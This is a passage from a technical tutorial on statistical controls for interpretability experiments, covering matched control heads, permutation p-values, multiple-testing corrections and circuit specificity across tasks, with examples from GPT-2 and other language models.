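Suppose that corrupting the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 0.8. Whether the path is specific depends on how large a drop the control heads, which are other heads in layers 7 and 8, cause through the same query. It also depends on what happens when the replacement value comes from a control prompt, a sentence that repeats the same name in the same position.

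### Choosing control heads

Control heads should resemble the tested heads in everything except the property the claim is about. A closer match lets the comparison rule out more alternative explanations.

| Control heads | Explanation ruled out | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of random heads from the whole model | Patching any heads does this much damage | The tested heads are in more influential layers |
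| Random heads from the same layers | Any heads at this depth would do | The tested heads read the relevant tokens, and any head that reads them would do |
| Heads from the same layers with similar attention | Reading these tokens is enough | The tested heads carry other information, or matter for many tasks |
| Other heads that feed the same receiver | Any sender to this receiver would do | The sender affects other receivers just as strongly |

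For a path claim, the control heads should go through the same path-patching test as the sender. The 218 passes that test every head in layers 0 to 8 against the query of head 9.9 therefore give both the main result and its controls. Controls for sets of heads take more passes. If the claim is about four heads patched together, the experimenter also has to patch the heads in each control set together, which takes two passes per set for each pair of prompts. With 1,000 sets and 200 pairs, that is 400,000 passes.

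*The Key Handoff* compares paths through heads in the same layer, so the paths are matched for depth. In one test, the eight best heads carried 69% of the effect under study and beat every random set of eight. They also beat the eight lowest-ranked heads by 1.14 logits, but that comparison is easier because those heads had already ranked last.

A random head may also be unable to carry the signal. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B prepares a rhyme, following a path from the last word of a line through selected heads to the newline token after it. The selected heads were those that attended most from the newline to that word. Random sets of heads had no effect, whatever their size. But a head that hardly attends to the word can't carry much information from it, so control heads that attend to it about as much as the selected heads do would be a harder test.

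Matching control heads on attention leaves fewer to choose from. The S-Inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John", and layers 7 and 8 may contain few other heads that do. If so, the experimenter has to accept a looser match and should report how close it is.

### Turning control draws into a p-value

Suppose an experimenter draws $B$ control sets, and $k$ of them have an effect at least as large as that of the tested set. The p-value is

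$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The 1s count the tested set as one of the draws. If the tested set were no different from the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$.

The more obvious formula, $k/B$, gives zero when no control matches the tested set. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is dangerous when there are many tests. Suppose a researcher tests 30,000 genes, none of which has an effect, with 1,000 random draws each. About 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and these will remain significant under any correction, because multiplying zero by a correction factor still gives zero.

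The number of draws limits how small a p-value can be, and therefore how many paths an experimenter can test. The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| Control draws | Smallest possible p | Most paths that can be tested at a corrected level of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1 |
| 250 | 1/251 = 0.0040 | 12 |
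| 1,000 | 1/1,001 = 0.0010 | 50 |

The draws must be different from one another, a condition that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states for permutation tests. If only 20 heads qualify as controls for a single sender, drawing from them 1,000 times measures the same 20 heads repeatedly, so the smallest possible p-value is still 0.048 rather than 0.001.

### A head-removal study with matched controls

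*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how such controls work in practice. Huang removes whole heads rather than testing paths, but a path test needs the same checks.

The task is to continue a repeated sequence of four random words. After "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3", the right answer is "w4". Huang removed GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. Huang used half of the 200 prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them.

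#### The wrong hook

While auditing existing code, Huang found a faulty hook that acted after the output matrix $W_O$ had combined the heads. Suppose two heads output 2 and 1, and $W_O$ writes their sum to one channel and their difference to another, giving (3, 1). Removing the first head should leave (1, −1). The faulty hook sets the first channel to zero, which leaves (0, 1), and the remaining 1 still depends on both heads.

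Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty hook had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057). The two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Matched controls wouldn't reveal this error, because the code would mishandle the control heads in the same way.

#### Accuracy at its limits

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0% of a second set that asked for simple sums, so accuracy was at or near its limits on both tasks. The average log-probability of the right word on the copying prompts was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of 44%, so the model often gave a low probability to answers that counted as correct.

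#### The five heads and their controls

| Heads removed | Average fall in log-probability (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Five random heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A fall of 0.412 nats (natural-log units) cuts the right answer's probability by about a third. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind matched the effect of the chosen heads, so p = 1/1,001 in both comparisons.

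The ranges measure different things. The first is a 95% bootstrap interval over prompts. To compute it, Huang resampled the 100 test prompts with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the average each time. This interval shows how much the result for these five heads might change with other prompts of the same kind. The other two ranges contain the middle 90% of the control draws, so they show how much the result varies from one set of heads to another.

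Each figure is an average over heads removed one at a time, so Huang could build all the control sets from the 144 measurements already made. However, the study doesn't show what happens when all five heads are removed at once. None of the five is among the induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified in the same model, although induction heads are the standard explanation for this kind of copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers. The controls show that these heads matter more than others at the same depth, but they don't show what the heads do.

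#### A result that weakened on rerun

Huang also tested whether the heads mattered more for copying than for the sums. Removing them lowered the log-probability by 0.139 nats more on copying than on the sums, where it fell by about 0.273 nats. Removing random sets of heads gave an average difference of 0.011 nats, and p was 0.078.

Huang committed to reporting the results of a larger version, with 500 prompts per task, before running it. The chosen heads again beat both sets of controls on copying (p = 0.001), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the same difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). The evidence supports sender specificity in both models, but task specificity only in DistilGPT2. The sums are a weak comparison even in DistilGPT2, because it can't do them. Comparing the damage across several tasks that the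 model performs well would be more informative.

### When the verdict depends on the controls

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026), the kind and number of random draws changed the conclusions. The study compared 12 ways of finding the attention heads that a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, uses to look at the relevant part of an image. Each method picked 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, and each set went through two tests:

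- Steering forces the heads to attend to one of four pictures in a grid. The score is the right answer's probability when they attend to the right picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.
- Masking stops the heads from attending to the image. The score is the resulting fall in the right answer's probability when the image shows the answer, minus the fall when the image is unrelated.

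None of the 12 sets of heads steered the model's answer significantly better than random sets from the same layers, with p-values from 0.14 to 1. One set scored 0.148 on steering, but its random controls averaged 0.147, so the score is not evidence that these particular heads direct the answer.

Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84 across the 12 methods. A score of 0.148 looks like a large effect compared with the lowest of these controls and a failure compared with the highest. According to Kadir and Sonntag, two earlier papers on such heads had each used only one random set as a control.

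The result also depended on the choice of control heads. One set had a p-value of 0.33 against heads from the same layers, but it beat all 20 controls that were also matched for attention to images, giving a p-value of 0.048. This is weak evidence of steering because it doesn't survive correction for 12 tests. Kadir and Sonntag used the steering strength from earlier work, and a pilot suggested that several sets might stand out from random ones with weaker steering.

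Masking gave much clearer results. The set that scored 0.148 on steering scored 0.126 on masking, while its random controls averaged −0.001. The 100 heads with the most attention to images scored −0.002, so strong attention to images isn't enough to make a head necessary. Sets of 200 and 400 random heads scored at most 0.025, so masking more heads doesn't explain the result.

With 20 controls, however, even this set could only reach p = 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, without letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. With 12 tests, 0.048 becomes 0.57. They therefore drew 250 controls for the two strongest sets. Both sets beat all 250, which gave them a corrected p-value of 12 × 1/251, just under 0.048. The other ten sets kept 20 controls and couldn't have reached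 significance after correction however large their effects, so their failure to reach it isn't evidence that they have no effect.

An interval over prompts doesn't make up for drawing too few random sets of heads. On another group of tasks, a chosen set of heads scored 0.139 on steering and a layer-matched random set scored 0.102. The interval for the difference excluded zero (0.025 to 0.049), but it only accounts for variation between test items. The study used a single random set there, and another draw might have reversed the result.

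### Testing many heads or paths

Bonferroni's correction is impractical for a full search, because testing all 28,512 edges between heads in GPT-2 small would require at least 570,239 control draws for each edge.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses an alternative that takes less computation, a max-statistic permutation test. It measures each head's effect on 200 pairs of prompts. If a head had no effect, its score on any pair would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore flips the sign of all the scores for a random selection of pairs, recalculates every head's average and records the largest. After 5,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of those maxima becomes the threshold for every head.

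In the earlier example of 144 heads with no real effect and a random error of 0.1 logits, a head chosen in advance would need an effect of about 0.16 logits to pass a one-sided test at 0.05. The max-statistic threshold would be about 0.34 logits, because the largest of 144 random errors is usually much bigger than a typical one.

This test shows that a head's effect differs from zero, which may not mean much. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), 94 of 96 heads shifted their attention significantly after correction. The paper therefore compares the layer of interest with three control layers, and the result depends on what it compares:

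| Layer of interest | Control layers | Ratio of the shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest head | Median head | 4.5 |
| Median head | Median head | 1.90 |
| Largest head | Largest head | 1.16 |

The first ratio is misleading because it compares the best head in one group with a typical head in another. The paper reports the second ratio. A researcher who picks the strongest path in a search should likewise compare it with the strongest path that the same search finds among the controls.

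### A worked example: the S-Inhibition heads

For the claim about head 8.6 and the query of head 9.9, the sender controls are the other 20 heads in layers 7 and 8. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose head 8.6 causes a drop of 0.8 and the strongest control causes a drop of 0.3. No control matches head 8.6, so p = 1/21 = 0.048. If one control had caused a drop of 0.9, p would be 2/21 = 0.095, and the claim would fail.

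The next step is to compute a confidence interval over prompts for the gap of 0.5 between head 8.6 and the strongest control. If the gap varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 1.0, its standard error over 200 pairs is $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. This calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If they come from 15 templates, resampling whole templates is safer.

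Suppose the researcher wants to test all 12 edges from the four S-Inhibition heads to the three main Name Movers. Bonferroni's correction then requires a p-value of 0.0042 or less for each edge, but 20 controls can't give a p-value below 0.048. More draws won't help, because those layers have no more heads.

One solution is to test the four heads as a group, using their average drop. Two of them are in layer 7 and two in layer 8, and each layer has ten other heads. There are 45 ways to choose two heads from ten, which gives 45 × 45 = 2,025 layer-matched control sets. If none of these sets has an average drop as large as that of the S-Inhibition heads, p is 1/2,026, or about 0.0005.

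That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 2,025 control sets are drawn from the same 20 heads. If a single S-Inhibition head caused the whole effect and the other 23 heads in those layers did nothing, the group would still beat every control set. Allowing the control sets to include S-Inhibition heads would reveal such a case, and gives 66 × 66 = 4,356 possible sets, including the tested one.

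| What is true of the heads | p, tested heads excluded from controls | p, tested heads allowed in controls |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute equally | 1/2,026 = 0.0005 | 1/4,356 = 0.0002 |
| Only one contributes | 1/2,026 = 0.0005 | 726/4,356 = 0.17 |

In the second row, one random set in six contains the head that matters and does just as well as the tested group. Excluding the tested heads from the random sets tests whether the group has something that the other heads lack, while allowing them in tests whether the group as a whole is unusual. A study can report both results if they are clearly labelled. Controls can also contain an important part of the route by accident, as happened in Gupta and colleagues' study of cues, so it helps to list the heads or layers in the strongest control sets.

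### Source prompts with different information

A good source prompt for testing information specificity has the same format as the main one but lacks the information that the path supposedly carries.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* applies this to abstract patterns. Each prompt contains examples of a rule, such as ABA or ABB, made from arbitrary words, and the model has to complete another example. The study copied the outputs of certain "induction" heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. In the main test, the two prompts shared words. The table compares accuracy for the ABA rule in this test with accuracy in two controls: one with a "shuffled" source, which had the same rule but different words, and one with random heads.

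| Model | No patch | Same rule, shared words | Same rule, different words | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

The study claims that these heads carry the rule. The shuffled-word result in Llama fits this claim well and is evidence against the heads carrying particular words, because changing every word made no difference. In Gemma, the different-word source produced 69% of the improvement, and in Qwen only 52%, so the heads in those two models seem to carry something about the words as well.

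The shuffled source doesn't prove that the heads carry the rule, since both sources also have the same format and number of examples. A source with the other rule tests this. When the target prompt had no examples, patching induction and retrieval heads together from an ABA source made the model tend to complete the pattern with A. Patching from an ABB source into the same target prompt made it tend to answer B. The retrieval heads help supply the answer word, so this result applies to the two groups together.

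The control used as many random heads as there were heads in the circuit, but didn't match their layers, so it doesn't rule out an effect of depth. In Llama, patching the random heads raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 23.5 for the induction heads, so patching almost any heads from a ten-example prompt may help a little.

#### When the control hardly changes anything

One information control for head 8.6 changes only the place and object. The path passes this control if the change causes less than a quarter of the main drop. If the main drop is 0.8, the control drop must be below 0.2, so a control drop of 0.05 passes easily.

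A path could pass the specificity test simply because the control source barely changes the head's output. Suppose swapping the names changes that output by a vector of length 4 and lowers the score by 0.8, while replacing the place and object changes it by a vector of length 0.2 and lowers the score by 0.05. The drop per unit of change is then 0.8/4 = 0.2 for the names and 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 for the control, so the control information has the larger effect relative to the size of the change. Studies should therefore report how much each source changes the head's output.

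The claim also includes random changes of the same size as the real one. These avoid this problem, but they will hardly affect a receiver that reads only a few directions. The residual stream in Gemma 2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random change typically puts only about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 2%, of its length along any particular direction. A real output from a different prompt, chosen because it changes the sender by a similar amount, is a stricter control.

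### Randomly initialised models

Another control is to run the whole analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so any mechanism the analysis finds in it must be an artefact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of test. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared, according to standard statistics, to respond to photographs.

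In the paper, simple classifiers trained on the activations of BERT, an early language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing at every layer. But the results at every layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. The words themselves contain a lot of information about sentiment, and some of it remains after passing through random layers.

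*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with sparse features. It randomised models by replacing either every weight or every weight except the trained vectors for input and output words. Automated scores for how well descriptions fitted the randomised models' features were much closer to the scores for trained models than to those for a control designed to score at chance.

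These studies tested whether information is present or describable, not whether it travels along a path. A fully random model is an awkward control for path patching because it can't do the task. Its logit difference would be close to zero on both clean and corrupted prompts, so the recovery fraction would have a denominator near zero. It is more useful to run the same search on the random model and record the largest raw effect. *Dead Salmons* also suggests randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained model, either of which would keep more of the original model intact.

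The paper calls beating a random model a low bar. Beating one shows that the effect depends on training, but other paths in the trained model might pass the same test just as easily.

### Formal tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit. They applied these to two circuits built into synthetic models, which passed all three, and to four that researchers had found in trained models:

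| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts, and lower on the rest | None |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with scores unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as edges from randomly added paths | Induction and docstring completion |

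The IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years both failed all three tests. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on how well it matched the model.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the data don't show a difference, and a small or noisy sample makes that more likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss real differences.

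Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. They drew 100 of these and tested whether the real circuit would beat at least 90% of all circuits built this way. To conclude that it would at the 0.05 level, the real circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

The IOI circuit matched the full model significantly better than random circuits did, even when those contained 90% of the model, so it is far from arbitrary despite failing the ideal tests. For the docstring circuit, the result depended on which random circuits were used for comparison. Removing the docstring circuit did more damage than removing random circuits made only from edges outside it, but not more than removing random circuits drawn from the whole model, which could include some of its edges.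 The S-Inhibition example involved the same choice, whether to exclude or allow the tested heads.

#### Later criticism

Testing one edge at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it is larger than it needs to be. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that removing any single component may break a circuit even though removing several together leaves it working. For example, if one head adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3, removing either changes the result, but removing both does not.

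A second problem is that a circuit can beat random ones without being the only good explanation. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the model perfectly. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 distinguishes the two circuits, because the model then outputs 1 but the circuit with only B still outputs 0.

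Real searches also produce such alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC found substantially different circuits when only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 sequence-copying circuits from five models, with prompts made of rarer or more common tokens. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges found with most kinds of token recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

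Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim about a path therefore needs edge-level controls. For head 8.6, these would include its edges to receivers other than head 9.9, because a test that restores the head's whole output can succeed even if the edge to head 9.9 contributes nothing.

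## Testing the path on other behaviours and inputs

Suppose the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 has a larger effect than the edge from any control head, and has passed the information control. Corrupting it might still damage many other behaviours, for example if head 9.9 also copies words in other tasks. To test whether the path is specific to one behaviour, the experimenter patches it on other tasks and compares the damage. Another test keeps the task and changes the inputs, which shows whether a path found on one set of prompts also works on others.

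### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure behaviour specificity for whole circuits. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit found for task $B$. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

This is the damage from removing the task's own circuit, minus the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that the task depends on its own circuit no more than on the others. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the drops are in percentage points:

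| Task measured | IOI circuit removed | Year-comparison circuit removed | Capital-city circuit removed | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 60 | 10 | 20 | 60 − 15 = 45 |
| Comparing years | 40 | 45 | 20 | 45 − 30 = 15 |
| Capital cities | 50 | 20 | 35 | 35 − 35 = 0 |

The gap compares numbers within a row, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect it. But someone studying a single path usually wants to know what else that path does, which its column shows. IOI has a gap of 45, yet removing its circuit also lowers performance on the other two tasks by 40 and 50 points. That circuit matters far more to IOI than the other circuits do, but it isn't specific to IOI. A study should therefore report the whole table.

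The average can also hide a single overlap. If removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy by 50 points and removing five other circuits lowers it by 50, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the gap is 40, even though one of the other removals does just as much damage. Because accuracy can't fall below zero, two removals that each reduce it to zero also give a gap of 0, even if one changed the logits much more.

### Heads, MLP blocks and neurons on six tasks

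Li and Subramani measured the gap on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG or relevance patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit contained every component kept for at least half of the prompts. They set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts, then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

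| Units removed | Ranking method | Gap, set to zero | Gap, set to the mean | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

The gaps are in percentage points. Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, and the table gives the median over models and tasks.

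Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are similar from prompt to prompt, but removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they cover only about 4% of the neurons that rank highly on a given prompt.

This low consistency matters in IOI, for example, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also tested sparse features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher who traces a path through neurons or features may therefore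 need a separate path for each group of names.

#### The role of MLP blocks

The small gaps for heads and MLP blocks are less surprising given what those circuits contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, it includes all 28 MLP blocks. Setting that many blocks to zero would make the model fail at almost any task. A matched control is also impossible, because a model with 26 MLP blocks doesn't have another 24 to remove. These gaps therefore provide little evidence about whether individual heads are specific.

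In a more direct follow-up test, Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the start of the prompt. Another, in layer 15, reads the digits in addition, the true-or-false values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. A path through this head might carry the claimed information in each task without being specific to any of them.

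Overlap between circuits can't replace a removal test. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. By this measure, changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

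### Why a path can be specific when its components are not

Li and Subramani removed whole components rather than individual paths, so their results don't settle whether any particular path is specific to a behaviour. Setting a head to zero cuts all of its outgoing edges. For example, if head H sends a signal of 3 to receiver R1, which only task A uses, and another signal of 3 to receiver R2, which only task B uses, setting H to zero removes both signals.

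| What the experimenter removes | Drop on task A | Drop on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Head H | 3 | 3 |
| Edge H → R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Edge H → R2 | 0 | 3 |

The head isn't specific to either task, but each edge is specific to one. Two tasks can also share every edge on a route, so a component gap near zero isn't evidence for or against a specific path. For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't assume a path is specific to IOI just because the search used only IOI prompts.

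The same difference affects tests that restore a circuit. Suppose task A also needs an edge from H to a third receiver, and the search misses it. A component-level test keeps all of H's output, which restores the missing edge too, so the incomplete circuit appears to work perfectly. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges and reveals the omission. This explains why the component-level scores that Bayat Makou and colleagues found were too high, by 22 percentage points in their smallest model and 85 in their largest.

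### When two tasks share a route

A path that fails the behaviour test may do the same useful job in several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* examined this in GPT-2 medium by comparing IOI with the Colored Objects task. A typical Colored Objects prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

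The researchers traced both tasks with path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 different heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both. The main difference is that three "content gatherer" heads take over from the inhibition heads in Colored Objects. They attend to the question and direct the mover heads towards the right colour.

An overlap of 78% would mean little in some studies, such as Li and Subramani's, where the EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma models overlapped by 62% to 100%. The GPT-2 medium result is more informative because it covers only heads and because the overlap with other tasks was much smaller. Only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for comparing years also belonged to the IOI circuit, and only 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming capital cities belonged to both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits.

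The result may not hold in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, none of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI were among the top ten for Colored Objects, although several of the IOI heads also copied words in Colored Objects.

#### Repairing one task with another's mechanism

The researchers directly tested whether the shared heads do the same job, since overlap doesn't show this. GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. The researchers forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours.

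Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI mechanism predicts. The researchers had to know the right answer to make this change, so the experiment shows only what the route can do with their intervention.

Cross-task removal identifies the behaviours that depend on a path, which may be only some of those the path could support. Corrupting the path from the inhibition heads to the queries of the mover heads harms IOI, but in Colored Objects it improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. By the removal test, the path is specific to IOI, yet the repair shows that it can also steer a choice between colours if its inputs are right.

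#### Is reuse a failure?

Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may be part of how models generalise, because a model that can retrieve and combine information in one context can apply the same operations in another. *Circuit Component Reuse* adds the practical argument that if every task had its own circuit, understanding all the circuits would be no easier than understanding the whole model.

These are good reasons not to treat a small specificity gap as a failure of path tracing, but it still contradicts the claim that a path is specific to one behaviour. That matters most to someone who wants to switch off one behaviour by cutting a path, because the cut would also damage others.

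A small gap doesn't establish useful reuse either, because every task may need the same component for basic processing. If the path helps the model choose between listed options, corrupting it should make the model choose another listed option, such as "John" instead of "Mary" or "black" instead of "blue". If the path does basic processing, corrupting it should also make unrelated words more likely. The experimenter can check this with the logits already recorded for the main test.

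### The same behaviour on different inputs

Differences between prompts can make a circuit look specialised when it isn't. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this effect in their 75 sequence-copying circuits. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model then had to produce the target. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them.

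At first, the circuits seemed specialised. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common. Circuits from the two rarer frequency bands were correct on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were correct on only 71.7% of prompts with rare words.

To test whether the structural differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in every condition and added the edges found for only one. If the added edges served that condition in particular, accuracy should rise mainly there. They calculated

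$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average rise in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{rise in accuracy on the edges' own condition}}$$

A value of 1 means that the edges help equally in all conditions, and 0 means that they help only in their own. In the largest model, the two rises in accuracy were 0.733 and 0.756, which gives a value of 0.97. The other four models had values from 0.81 to 0.96. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The edges that looked specialised therefore helped almost equally for words of any frequency.

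#### Several circuits for one behaviour

Much of the apparent specialisation came from the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted every circuit three times, with new prompts each time. Between 87% and 93% of the edges that seemed specific to a condition appeared in only one of the three attempts. In the largest model, circuits for the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average, barely more than the 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Even so, a circuit worked about as well on prompts from another attempt as on prompts from its own.

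Because the search is noisy, a path missing from one extracted circuit may appear in the next. The researchers recommend extracting the circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the runs. Comparisons between tasks need the same repeats, because otherwise a difference between two tasks' circuits could be noise.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. Edges found for one condition helped it by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than they helped the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The difference disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zero, but that also left the larger models near chance accuracy, with little room to detect a difference. The circuits also didn't distinguish between token positions, so they could have missed bands that use an edge at different positions.

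#### A control with a known difference

A finding of no specialisation is convincing only if the method can detect specialisation when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

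Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the last three layers broke only the copying rule, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers broke only the memorised rule. The researchers then ran their usual search and transfer tests on these six.

| Comparison in the six models | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits for the same rule | 0.79 |
| Overlap between circuits for different rules | 0.21 |
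| Overlap expected from circuit size alone | 0.14 |
| Transfer efficiency between rules | −0.06 |

Edges found for one rule didn't help with the other, so the method can detect a real difference. But this difference is unusually clear, since one rule relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. The control doesn't show that the method could distinguish between two routes through neighbouring heads in a pretrained model.

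The Mary and John claim covers both name orders, so it needs a similar test. One such test selects the path using only sentences that begin with "Mary and John", then measures its effect on sentences that begin with "John and Mary". If the drop is 0.80 in the first order and 0.76 in the second, 95% of the effect transfers. The information control also needs repeating in the second order, because a similar drop doesn't prove that the path carries the same information.

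### Filtering out paths for other skills

Natural text often requires several skills at once, so a circuit for copying repeated words might also contain paths for arithmetic if some of the texts include sums. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove such paths from circuits in GPT-2 small.

They make two altered versions of each text. The "background" version is meant to capture the effects of other skills in the text, and the "self" version captures what the model would predict from the last token alone. They use ACDC to find circuits for all three versions, then score each path by

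$$\text{skill effect} = \frac{\text{samples with the path in the original circuit but in neither altered one}}{\text{all samples}}$$

Suppose a path appears in the original circuits of 80 out of 100 samples, and for 15 of those it also appears in an altered circuit. Its score is (80 − 15)/100 = 0.65. Another path appears in the original circuits of 95 samples, but for 70 of those it also appears in an altered circuit, so it scores 0.25. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.6 to 0.7 worked best.

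Random variation in the search is unlikely to produce such high scores. If a path appeared independently in each of the three circuits with probability $p$, its expected score would be $p(1-p)^2$, which never exceeds 0.15.

The choice of threshold still matters. An earlier version of the paper, *Skill Path* (2024), lists several three-step paths for continuing repeated sequences, with scores from 0.60 to 0.63. A threshold of 0.65 would discard them all. The score measures how often a path appears, not how much it changes the answer.

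More fundamentally, the filter imposes specificity instead of testing it. It discards any path that the model also uses regularly on the background text, even if the skill depends on that path. If models reuse many of their paths, the remaining ones will give an incomplete account of the skill.

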